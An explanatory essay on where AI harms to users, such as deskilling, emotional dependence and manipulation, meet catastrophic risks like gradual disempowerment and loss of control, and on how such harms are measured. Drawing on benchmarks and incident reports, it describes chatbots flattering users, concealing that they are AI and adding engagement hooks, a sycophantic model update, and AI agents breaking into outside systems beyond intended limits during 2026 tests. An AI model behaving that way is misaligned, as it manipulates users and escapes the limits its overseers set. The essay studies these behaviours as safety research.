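Institutions have responded to skill loss before. Gan and Gan note that US rules bar airline pilots from serving unless they have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their active status. In 2013, the aviation regulator encouraged more manual flying after an increase in handling errors. But three years later, a government auditor found that the regulator had no process to ensure that pilots who relied on automation stayed proficient at flying manually.

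These examples show that regulators can act when they know which skill matters and can see what happens without it. It is harder to notice that a government has become slightly less responsive to its citizens. Resistance may also depend on the controls that AI would weaken. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so workers have the most leverage early on, before there is much evidence of a problem.

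Jedlička's critique therefore makes a smooth, unopposed decline seem less likely, but it doesn't establish that people would keep their influence. He expects the future to branch in several directions, possibly with major social conflict.

A related objection is that humans will still own the AI companies and hold political office, and can change course if they dislike the results. But a company or country that changed course alone could fall behind its competitors, so everyone might prefer a slower transition and still fail to agree on one.

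People may also adapt to AI as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine only have to evaluate results, whereas people using an agent have to authorise actions and keep track of a plan. They also doubt that people will have enough time to adapt, because agents are improving quickly. This is a good reason not to rely on adaptation, though it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

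*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online commentary, questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might give them more effective control over their circumstances. For instance, a tenant whose AI can read a 400-page planning proposal and draft an objection gains influence over the council.

How well this answers the argument depends on whose instructions the most powerful AI systems follow. The tenant gains little if the developer and the council have much better systems and no longer need the tenant's support. People could also become healthier and richer under AI management while losing any way to insist that this continue. Some would accept that arrangement, but they would still have less power.

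There is little agreement on how likely this is. One guess, in the same commentary, is that the risk is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant gave a 10% chance of catastrophe from gradual disempowerment and "value lock-in" (one set of values becoming permanently fixed), or 5% with practical safeguards. These are two people's judgements, and neither is based on a measured rate.

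### What researchers can measure so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the step from individual to society-wide losses "highly speculative" and adds that researchers lack methods to detect or measure such combined effects. It says the same of the concern that weaker decision-making skills could leave people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors.

Employment is easier to measure, and the early evidence is mixed. According to the same report, national studies in Denmark and the United States found no clear relationship between AI and overall employment, but other studies found falling employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. Employment data can help show whether AI is replacing human labour, but they don't establish whether people are losing political influence, since either can happen without the other.

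The early stages of gradual disempowerment might look much like ordinary progress, with cheaper services, higher output and satisfied users, so the absence of visible harm is weak evidence against it. For the same reason, people who believe the hypothesis need to specify what would count against it. One useful test would be whether governments become less responsive to citizens as they rely less on taxing citizens' work. If governments stayed responsive even where AI had replaced much of the workforce, the claim that institutions serve people because they need people would look much weaker.

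## Where is the line between these harms and catastrophic risks?

No single criterion separates harms to users, such as losing a skill by relying on a chatbot, from catastrophic risks, such as losing control of civilisation, even though they seem like different kinds of problem. Permanent loss on a global scale comes closest, but gradual disempowerment could meet that standard while developing as slowly and quietly as any harm to users. People who worry about harms to users often dismiss catastrophic risks as a distraction, and vice versa.

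"Catastrophic" has no fixed meaning. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts used a scale that classed harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use the word for risks that affect about 10% of the world's population, roughly 800 million people, but from which humanity could eventually recover. They call a risk existential if humanity could never recover its full potential.

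AI has so many users that even small individual harms could together pass such thresholds. A loss of $100 for each of a billion users comes to $100 billion. Few people would call that a catastrophe, so a sensible definition has to depend on how badly each person is harmed as well as on the total.

### Seven ways to draw the line

As Kasirzadeh explains in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), researchers usually separate existential risks from social ones by scope and by whether society could recover. Others ask whether the harm has happened yet, how fast it arrives, who causes it, or whether anyone can test for it. The table applies these criteria to three harms to users, to gradual disempowerment, and to a sudden loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them. The last two columns mostly describe the expectations of people who worry about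 these scenarios.

| Criterion | Skill loss | Emotional dependence | Manipulation | Gradual disempowerment | Sudden loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone observed it? | Yes for learning; disputed for experienced workers | Yes in individuals; small average effects | Yes as attempts; little evidence of lasting effects | Not across a society | Some precursors, but no catastrophe |
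| Severity per person | Usually mild | Mild for most, grave for a few | From trivial to grave | Possibly mild for years | Up to death |
| Scale | Potentially most users | A minority of users | Potentially most users | Whole societies | Potentially everyone |
| Speed | Months or years | Weeks to years | Seconds to months | Years or decades | Possibly days or less |
| Reversibility | Often, with practice | Often, but not always | Beliefs may revert; actions may not | Possibly permanent | Possibly permanent |
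| Who causes it? | Product design and users' habits | Product design and users' circumstances | Outsiders, companies or training | Many competing organisations | AI systems, after human decisions to build and deploy them |
| Can current tests detect it? | Partly | Partly | Partly | No accepted measure | Only some warning signs |

Critics of doomsday predictions tend to draw the line by whether anyone has observed a harm. This puts all three harms to users on one side and both of the larger scenarios on the other. But the observed harms are narrower than their names suggest. Researchers have seen people do worse at fractions minutes after losing an assistant, but they have not seen adults lose the ability to reason. The line also moves over time. When Weidinger and colleagues warned in 2021 about misplaced trust in humanlike assistants, ChatGPT did not exist, and much of their warning was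 a forecast.

Severity per person is a poor way to separate these harms from catastrophic risks. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns et al., 2025) describes a lawsuit in which a mother alleged that a Character.AI chatbot contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company denied the allegations. If such a claim is true, the harm to that family is as severe as any that a catastrophe could cause. But someone living through a catastrophe such as gradual disempowerment might be healthy, comfortable and unaware of having lost anything.

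Scale is a better dividing line, but how people's harms are connected matters more than how many people are affected. If a million people each become a little lonelier, most of the harm is separate, and one person can be helped without helping the rest. A loss of control over AI would affect everyone through the same chain of events. Widely used models have made harms to users more connected, since a company can change how a chatbot treats hundreds of millions of people with one update.

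Speed is a poor way to distinguish these harms from catastrophic risks. A manipulative message can work in seconds, while greenhouse gases can take generations to change the climate irreversibly. Kasirzadeh compares slow-moving AI risks to climate change for this reason.

Reversibility is the strongest reason to treat catastrophe differently. Grey and Segerie point out that humanity could not learn from an existential mistake and install better safeguards afterwards, whereas a programmer who has forgotten how to debug can usually relearn the skill. But some harms to individuals are permanent too, such as a suicide or a marriage that ended on a chatbot's advice, so the criterion has to be whether a *society* can recover.

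In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) would count disempowerment as existential only if people permanently lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and had no realistic means of regaining it. This definition is clear but difficult to use in advance, because citizens who have lost influence over their government can't tell whether the loss is permanent.

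Asking who causes the harm does little to separate these harms from catastrophic risks, because the same organisations are involved in both. Experts in the *Prioritization* study assigned the highest responsibility for nearly all 24 risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and others affected by AI to be the most vulnerable. One expert argued that companies deploying AI should answer for over-reliance if they ignore effective ways to reduce it, while another held users primarily responsible when they hand over decisions carelessly. They disagree about who ought to act, so better evidence about causes may not settle the matter.

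Gradual disempowerment shares features with both user harms and catastrophic risks. It resembles deskilling in its speed, its many ordinary causes and its possibly mild effects on each person. Its scale, possible permanence and lack of any observed case are closer to those of a sudden loss of control. People who agree on every fact will therefore rank it low if they consider slow harms less serious, and near the top if they care most about permanent ones. Grey and Segerie place "enfeeblement", people's growing dependence on AI for thinking they used to do themselves, in the same group of accumulating risks as the concentration of power.

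### Should "safety" include psychological harm?

Testability matters especially to engineers, who have to decide whether a product is safe enough to release. In safety engineering, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm, and harm has traditionally meant physical damage to people, property or the environment. Fearnley and colleagues would add psychological harm to this definition but leave out systemic harms, such as discrimination across a society or the erosion of democracy.

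They base their case partly on social media, where evidence of depression, addiction and body image problems led lawmakers to reconsider what online safety meant. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological". Fearnley and colleagues think engineers could adapt existing methods in a similar way. They give the example of a bow-tie diagram, which maps what could lead to an unwanted event and what could follow from it. For a chatbot that produces abusive messages, an engineer would:

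1. put the abusive message at the centre
2. list possible causes on the left, such as poor monitoring by the developer
3. add measures that could prevent it, such as testing the chatbot with hostile prompts
4. list consequences on the right, from brief upset to serious psychological harm
5. add measures that could limit the damage, such as a cap on how much someone can use the chatbot.

Systemic harms are much harder to analyse this way. They develop over long periods and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so nobody can identify them directly from a model's outputs. Fearnley and colleagues cite other researchers who call these harms "non-testable" in some sense. They also worry that safety could come to mean avoiding everything undesirable. The journalist Reed Albergotti compares this to asking the US workplace safety regulator to prevent discrimination and find jobs for laid-off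 workers.

This is a reasonable limit on what an engineer should certify, because a certificate that a chatbot will not weaken democracy would be worth very little if nobody knew how to check the claim. But the limit doesn't rank harms by importance. Fearnley and colleagues assign systemic harms to the broader field of ethical AI, and a government could still consider some of them more urgent than psychological harm.

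Their boundary also divides the harms to users. They define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, with a threshold low enough to include temporary frustration. A product that frustrates people can still be safe if the risk is acceptable. They also list "cognitive atrophy" among the harms that engineers might assess, though a person whose skills are fading may feel no distress.

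*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) places this proposal within a wider change in what people mean by safety. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by children against less powerful children. The concept expanded vertically to include milder acts, such as unintentional ones, and horizontally to new settings, such as workplaces and the internet.

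According to Fearnley and Habli, AI safety has expanded vertically to include users' mood and mental well-being, and horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential risk. Softer harms and existential risk are both recent additions compared with traditional safety engineering, though people who study existential risk sometimes see softer harms as not belonging in their field. One could object that a machine killing people falls within the engineers' definition of safety, whatever the number of deaths. The concern that humanity might survive but lose its agency fits that definition less well, and it is also the existential concern closest to the harms in a user's daily life.

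Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the expansion is good overall. It encourages companies to look for more kinds of harm and to specify which ones they have addressed. But it has also contributed to disputes over who belongs in the field, and if the term is vague enough, a company can present ordinary improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety. A company that calls its chatbot "safe" should therefore have to say which harms it means.

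### Can small harms accumulate into a catastrophe?

So far, the comparison has treated catastrophe as a separate kind of event. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term for "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Kasirzadeh quotes him and calls this the decisive view of existential risk. It fits familiar scenarios in which a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival.

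Her alternative is accumulative existential risk. On this view, smaller disruptions caused by AI build up and interact, weakening the systems that help a society recover from shocks. Eventually, an event that a healthier society could have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She draws on systems analysis, which studies how a disturbance spreads through connected parts, grows through feedback and can push the whole system past a tipping point.

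Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch their citizens closely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others worse. For instance, unemployed people who no longer trust the news may be easier to manipulate. A government that fears unrest may increase surveillance and provoke more resistance.

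If she is right, the same disruption could be a social harm today and help cause a collapse later, so the difference between social harm and existential risk is partly one of timing. It would then be a mistake to leave present harms entirely to people who don't study catastrophe. But Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications. Manipulation has a central role in her scenario, while fading skills and emotional dependence do not. AI companions are part of the background in her imagined 2040 and don't cause the collapse.

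The argument also depends on damage building up faster than people repair it. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and societies recover from a great deal. A wave of fraud may lead banks to improve their checks, which leaves them better prepared for the next one. The 2040 scenario shows how a collapse could happen without superintelligent AI, but as a thought experiment it can't show that repairs would fall behind.

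Gradual disempowerment is related to Kasirzadeh's accumulative path but ends differently. The accumulative path leads to a collapse that everyone would notice, whereas people could lose their influence over institutions without any such crisis, while public services and the economy kept working. Preparing for shocks would help with an accumulative collapse but might do little for people whose government no longer needed them.

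### Does concern about catastrophe crowd out present harms?

The dispute over priorities became heated in 2023, when governments began to discuss existential risk openly. A *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK's House of Lords considered fears for human survival exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out catastrophe.

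The same article also criticizes both camps from the perspective of poorer countries. It argues that a focus on existential risk can encourage investment that burdens people in the global South, while their present suffering gets little attention. It also argues that lists of immediate harms often reflect the concerns of rich countries too.

Part of the crowding-out claim is testable. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned participants to read either no headlines or five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. Participants then rated different outcomes.

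Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the two experiments that measured this. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this result. Participants in all groups of that experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

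These results are good evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about anything else. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an online commentary, treats the results as showing that the claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the experiments measured opinions after a handful of headlines, not budgets, research careers or time in parliament. A participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a ministry that hires ten people to study rogue AI can't spend the same money on researchers who study companion apps. The present harms that most concerned participants included bias, misinformation and job losses, so the results may not apply to emotional dependence.

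Gilardi draws a more modest conclusion in a University of Zurich article, which is that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

People who want action on AI may do better by talking about its effects on users than by warning of extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They report that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement. Several of the researchers work for advocacy or communications groups, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. Their findings are about what makes people concerned and don't show which risks are greatest.

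### The case for giving priority to rare disasters

The title of *Big bang, low bar* hints at the main reply to the *Nature* editorial: the larger a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. A simple calculation multiplies the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. If AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be:

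0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8 million

By this reasoning, even a small reduction in the probability would be worth a great deal. Many people who accept the argument would also count the generations who would never be born, which makes the figure far larger.

The result depends heavily on the probability. At one in a million, the same calculation gives 8,000 expected deaths, and nobody has data that could distinguish between the two probabilities. Estimates of present harms depend less on one uncertain number, and researchers can check whether a remedy has helped. Expected deaths also measure only the size of a problem, not how much another million dollars would reduce it. A government could rank extinction as the worse risk and still reasonably spend the next million on protecting teenagers from harmful AI companions, if it knew how to do that and had no good use for the money on the larger problem.

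### Causes that both kinds of harm share

The same work might sometimes reduce both risks, which would make the choice easier. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe an argument by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that suggests this. If a system pursues only the things it can measure among those a person cares about, it gains on them by sacrificing the rest. Under fairly mild assumptions, pushing hard enough on the measured things will eventually produce arbitrarily bad results for the person.

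A student with four free hours each evening provides a small example. Let *c* be the hours spent with an AI companion and *f* the hours spent with friends, and suppose that the student's well-being is *c* × *f*:

| Hours with companion | Hours with friends | Well-being | What the app measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

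The formula is invented, and students with no companion are not really at zero. But it shows why the problem can be hard to notice. Up to two hours, the app's measure and the student's well-being rise together, so the company would have evidence that more use is good for people. Beyond two hours, the app's measure keeps rising while the student's well-being falls. Researchers who worry about extinction describe the same pattern in a far more powerful system, with human survival among the things it fails to measure.

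Hadfield-Menell also applies the argument to groups. If a system ignores what some people care about, those people can end up worse off than before, rather than just missing out on the benefits. This gives safety researchers a technical reason to include people whom developers tend to overlook. However, workshop participants questioned how well the mathematics applies to real systems. The conclusion may not follow unless the things people care about are independent of one another, as the mathematics assumes.

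Shared causes are therefore a good reason to cooperate on how companies train AI and what they reward it for, but they matter less elsewhere. Better measures of users' well-being would do little to stop a terrorist from building a weapon, and securing a model against theft won't help children learn math.

### How 272 experts rated over-reliance

The *Prioritization* study covers both over-reliance and more dramatic risks, so they can be compared directly. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, experts considered 24 risks over the next five years. The study used the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which include "Overreliance and unsafe use".

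Over-reliance ranked eighth when experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th by expected severity. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first as a concern, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and tied with two other risks for the highest severity score.

The difference between eighth and 20th may reflect who answered each question. Everyone could choose over-reliance as a top concern, but only experts who reported relevant knowledge rated its severity, and they may be less worried about it than their colleagues. The severity scale may also have missed what concerned people. It covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses, privacy and damage to democracy, but had no category for lost skills, damaged relationships or mental health. An expert who expected AI to leave millions of people lonelier would have found it difficult to rate that as severe.

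The five-year limit also disadvantages slow harms. One expert chose loss of human agency as a top concern because the next five years might offer the best chance to avoid the worst outcomes, even if those outcomes came later. Another described over-reliance as something that "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing", which makes it hard to reverse once institutions depend on it. The researchers acknowledge that experts may have found it easier to imagine catastrophic outcomes from security failures than from gradual social change.

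Even so, experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even in a scenario where governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. This seems high for over-reliance, although the category includes unsafe use in hospitals, and a purely financial loss could count as a catastrophe. The figures are averages of the personal judgements of people who chose to take a survey about AI risk, and earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The low severity ranking is also a weak reason to neglect over-reliance, given what the scale left out.

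### Is "speculative" still the right word?

During tests in 2026, AI agents entered real computer systems belonging to outside organisations. People have therefore now observed some precursors of a loss of control, though not a catastrophe. This makes it harder than it was a few years ago to argue, as critics often do, that catastrophic risk is speculative while harm to users is real.

Sienicki and Sienicki use the word more precisely by breaking a route to catastrophe into steps: AI starts a dangerous process, the process has serious effects in the world, the effects spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, and society can't recover. Each step needs its own evidence. If an agent breaks into a company's network, that is evidence for the early steps, but we learn very little from it about whether people would fail to contain something much larger or fail to rebuild afterwards.

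Claims about long-term harm to users have a similar structure. Experiments suggest that copying answers from an assistant can leave someone less able to solve the next problem alone. To conclude that AI will weaken a generation's reasoning, one would also have to show that the loss lasts, that it extends to other kinds of thinking, and that schools and employers don't correct it. Nobody has shown any of this. The claim that years of nightly conversations with an AI companion will leave most users isolated is also a forecast.

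The later steps towards catastrophe are still much further from anything observed than the later steps towards widespread deskilling, which would need no new technology. But it is misleading to call catastrophic risks speculative and harms to users established, because much of what is claimed about each is a prediction. It is speculative to claim that AI will cause human extinction or that it will leave most people unable to think for themselves, but there is now evidence that AI agents can act outside the limits people intended and that a chatbot can get in the way of learning.

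## How can harms that build up over time be tested for?

To test for a harm that builds up over time, researchers have to observe both the person and the chatbot for long enough that the person could change. Most safety tests do neither, because an evaluator sends a model one prompt and inspects one reply.

Such tests miss effects that accumulate over many replies, and Ibrahim and colleagues identify two further problems. First, the tests assume a typical user, but models adapt to different people. Some models will refuse a dangerous request from a user who appears to be one kind of person and answer it for another. Second, the tests measure what a model writes rather than the harm itself, which occurs through changes in what someone believes, feels or does.

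### Planning a test of an interaction

Ibrahim and colleagues propose an alternative that starts by naming the harm and the person who suffers it. Evaluators then describe the context, meaning what the user wants and how they work with the system. Someone who has a chatbot write a whole essay and someone who asks for comments on a draft may use the same model, but the first gets much less writing practice.

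The next step is to write down how a feature of the model might lead to the harm. For example, a very empathetic model might lead someone in distress to rely on it and put off seeking professional help. Evaluators would then know to vary the empathy and measure the reliance and the delay. They can use questionnaires for feelings and beliefs, record what people do during and after the conversation, and assess the quality of what they produce.

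How long the test should last depends on the harm. A single session may be enough to study a manipulative message, but a gradual loss of friendships could take months to appear.

Evaluators can analyse real conversations, run experiments with volunteers, or have a language model play the user. Simulated users are cheap and can't be hurt, so they are attractive for studying situations that would be too risky for volunteers, such as a child's attachment to an AI companion.

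### A test for a homework assistant

Suppose a company wants to know whether its maths assistant stops 13-year-olds from learning algebra. A test of the interaction could look like this:

| Decision | Choice for the homework assistant |
|---|---|
| Harm | Pupils finish their homework but can't solve similar problems alone |
| Context | Algebra homework on a school night, often in a hurry and without a teacher |
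| Suspected cause | The assistant gives full solutions, so pupils copy them and miss the practice |
| What to vary | Some classes get an assistant that gives full solutions, some get one that asks for an attempt first, and some get none |
| What to measure during use | How often pupils try a problem before asking for help, and how often they ask only for the answer |
| What to measure afterwards | Scores on tests without AI, and the scores pupils expected to get |
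| How long | One school term, with tests at the start, halfway through, at the end and six weeks later |

The test six weeks after the end of term would show whether any loss lasts, which the short experiments on fractions could not. Asking pupils to predict their scores would show whether they notice the loss themselves. Homework marks are worth recording too, but they would probably rise even if pupils were learning less.

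Such a test needs many pupils. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations. The better-designed fractions experiment found an effect of 0.20, so:

16 / 0.20² = 400 pupils per group

The company would have to assign whole classes to each version, because classmates share answers. But classmates resemble one another, so each adds less information than a pupil from a different school would. With 25 pupils in a class and a correlation of 0.1 between classmates' scores, the trial would need 1 + (24 × 0.1) = 3.4 times as many pupils, or 1,360 pupils in about 54 classes per group. Adjusting for pupils' scores at the start of term would reduce the number needed, but the trial would still be large.

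Companies are unlikely to repeat a trial like that for every new model. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach: researchers first use human experiments to establish which behaviours cause harm, then check new models for those behaviours. If the trial showed that giving full solutions caused the harm, the company could count how often its next model gives them. This would again test single replies, but there would be evidence that the behaviour being counted causes harm.

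### Scoring models against a design code

EUDAIMONIA is a test of this kind that takes few resources to run. Huang and colleagues used it to check 26 models for behaviours such as flattery and claiming to have feelings. The benchmark is based on a "Social AI Design Code" with three principles: chatbots should be open about not being human, protect relationships between people, and not prolong conversations beyond what is useful to the user.

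Evaluators can check nine of the code's rules by reading a single reply from the chatbot. For instance, a chatbot should not claim to have a body or a daily routine, present itself as a substitute for human company when someone is lonely, or end with a hook that invites another message. These rules are defaults that an informed adult can override, for example by asking for role-play.

The test messages come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues used 322 real opening messages and had language models adapt others into 647 more. They matched each message with the rules that older models had broken when answering it, which gave 3,147 checks. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the replies.

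Overall, the 26 models failed most often by offering themselves as a replacement for human relationships (63% of the relevant checks), not disclosing that they were AI when a user seemed to treat them as a person (63%) and flattering the user (54%). Letting Claude Opus 4.6 reason for longer before replying made almost no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score higher than Grok-4.7 on general benchmarks but broke more rules, so developers can't assume these problems will disappear as models become more capable.

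The opening messages and first results became public in May 2026, so developers could have trained later models on them. To guard against this, Huang and colleagues kept a second set private. It contains 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable but a later one was not. The table compares some of the models on both sets:

| Model | Checks failed on opening messages | Checks failed in longer conversations |
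|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.7% | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% |

Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra did best on both, so their good results don't depend on having seen the questions. But between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o, the model that did better on opening messages did much worse than the other in longer conversations. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because a model fails a check in a longer conversation if any of its replies breaks the rule. ChatGPT wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, so the test can't show how the conversation would have developed from a model's own replies.

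In another experiment, Huang and colleagues had a simulated user continue 270 conversations for three more exchanges. Models broke a rule again in 82.4% of cases where their first reply had broken it, and broke it later in 45.9% of cases where their first reply had followed it. A model's first reply therefore helps predict its later ones, but a good first reply is only weak evidence that it will keep following the rule, at least for the three older models in this experiment and for messages chosen because they tend to cause trouble.

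Huang and colleagues say they measure precursors of harm, not harm itself. They justify the rules with court cases involving young users, advice from psychologists, and research on what makes people like one another, such as flattery and sharing personal details. These sources make the rules reasonable, but they don't show that a chatbot that says "we humans" makes anyone lonelier. The code also includes rules on notifications and time limits, which may matter more for prolonged use, but testers can't tell from a single reply whether a product follows them.

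### The same advice for different people

Advice to put every spare pound towards a credit card debt might suit someone with a steady salary, but it could leave someone with irregular work and no savings unable to pay the rent. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied how much safety ratings change when the evaluator knows who is asking.

The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money that contained no personal details. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, taking into account problems such as debt, illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each reply on a seven-point scale, once without seeing a client profile and once with one.

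The replies scored about 5 ("safe") when rated without a profile, but the same replies scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when rated for highly vulnerable clients. For moderately vulnerable clients, the score fell by about a point on health questions but barely changed on financial ones. For low-vulnerability clients, the replies scored 5 to 6.

Real users might mention their circumstances, so the researchers added one, three or five personal details to each question. This raised the rating for highly vulnerable clients from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile. Poor choice of details doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because on health questions the five details users said they were most likely to share overlapped almost completely with the five professionals considered most relevant. People may share less in practice than they say they would.

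The size of the gap is uncertain because no experts checked o3's ratings, and o3 might mark down almost any advice after reading that a client is poor, ill and isolated. The study also measures only predicted danger, since nobody acted on the advice. Even so, the study is a good reason not to rely on an average user. In the homework trial, for example, the company should report results separately for pupils who started out weak, since an average gain could hide a loss among them.

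### Do simulated users and model judges predict effects on people?

A model judge can often agree with people about whether a reply breaks a rule. In one of Huang and colleagues' checks, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human raters 82.2% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 86.7% of the time. The model was less reliable on flattery, agreeing with the raters in 70% of cases, compared with 90% agreement among the raters.

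The choice of judge also affects the scores. GPT-5.4 found engagement hooks in 79.3% of the relevant replies, while Claude Opus 4.6 found them in 49.3%. The overall ranking of models barely changed between judges, so a benchmark like this is better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model misbehaves.

But agreement with human raters only shows that the judge rates text as people do, and people are often wrong about how a message will affect someone else. For example, the AI companion's needy goodbye looked obviously manipulative but was the least effective tactic tested. A judge that identifies manipulative wording perfectly could therefore still be bad at predicting influence.

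Simulated users add further uncertainty. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play therapy clients, based on 58 profiles of people's beliefs, emotions and behaviour. The simulated clients talked for up to ten turns with eight models acting as counsellors. The researchers looked for seven kinds of harm, including encouraging dependency, and report clinically significant failures in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases, depending on the model.

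Those rates don't describe ordinary therapy conversations, because the simulated clients were trying to make the counsellor fail. If a conversation caused too little harm, the system revised the client's approach and tried again, for up to five rounds. Repeated attempts can turn a moderate failure rate into a very high one. If a counsellor failed in 40% of hostile conversations, the chance of at least one failure in five independent attempts would be:

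1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%

GPT-4o mini also played the client, revised the attacks and judged the results, so any flaw in the model could affect all three stages. Lee and colleagues found that its judgements agreed well with those of human annotators. The method is useful for finding out how a counsellor can go wrong over several turns, but not for estimating how many clients it would harm.

The medical trial by Bean and colleagues provides more direct evidence. It also tested simulated patients, which failed to predict the difficulties that real participants had with the same models. This may be because a language model playing a patient tends to describe symptoms clearly and understand the answer, while a worried person may do neither. Ibrahim and colleagues write that simulations can also misrepresent marginalised groups and make their members seem too alike.

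The gap between simulated and real people is probably wider for slow harms, since a simulated pupil doesn't lose math skills over time and a simulated user has no friendships to neglect. Developers can still use simulations to find problems and compare versions of a product. Before using a simulation to predict harm, they would need to run the same test with real people and check that the results match.

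### How much attention do these harms get?

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched papers from leading AI conferences to see which risks technical researchers study. Among about 18,000 papers published in 2025, they found only ten on threats to users' thinking or mental health and none on deskilling. More than 2,000 of the papers dealt with AI safety in some form, so the ten made up less than 0.5% of the safety papers.

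The search matched keywords in titles and abstracts, such as "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation" for deskilling, and "addiction", "over-reliance" and "dopamine" for addiction. There were too many papers to check the results by hand. The search could miss relevant papers that used different words. For example, the title *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* contains none of the deskilling terms. The search also concentrated on technical conferences, while much of the research on users appears in psychology, medicine and human-computer interaction. But even if the search missed nine out of ten relevant papers, the true total would be about 100, or 0.6% of the 18,000.

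Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five explanations:

- Companies give priority to risks that existing laws cover, such as discrimination.
- Companies want products that people trust and feel comfortable using, so they have a commercial reason to reduce errors and offensive content, but little reason to discourage heavy use.
- A toxic sentence is easy to identify, whereas a fading skill is hard to notice early on.
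- Researchers and companies prefer problems on which they can expect quick progress.
- Academic researchers follow the industry's priorities because companies have so much of the money, computing power and talent.

They acknowledge that the list rests heavily on their own perceptions. The difficulty of measurement is the most convincing explanation, since testing even a homework assistant would require a large trial. It can't be the only explanation, though, because EUDAIMONIA shows that researchers can test for some warning signs with fairly few resources.

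Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched developers' technical reports and system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's tests and risks. They covered seven model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, from 2022 to 2025. Deskilling and addiction received far less attention than discrimination, harmful content or cyberattacks. This search had limits too, since companies may not publish all their tests or may describe them elsewhere.

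Outside system cards, developers have published the studies of heightened attachment, sycophancy and manipulation described earlier, but none of these studies measures whether users lose skills.

A test protects users only if a bad result can change or delay a release. OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite testers' doubts. The company said afterwards that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. In October 2025 it announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI did not say in either announcement what level of sycophancy or reliance would be too high.

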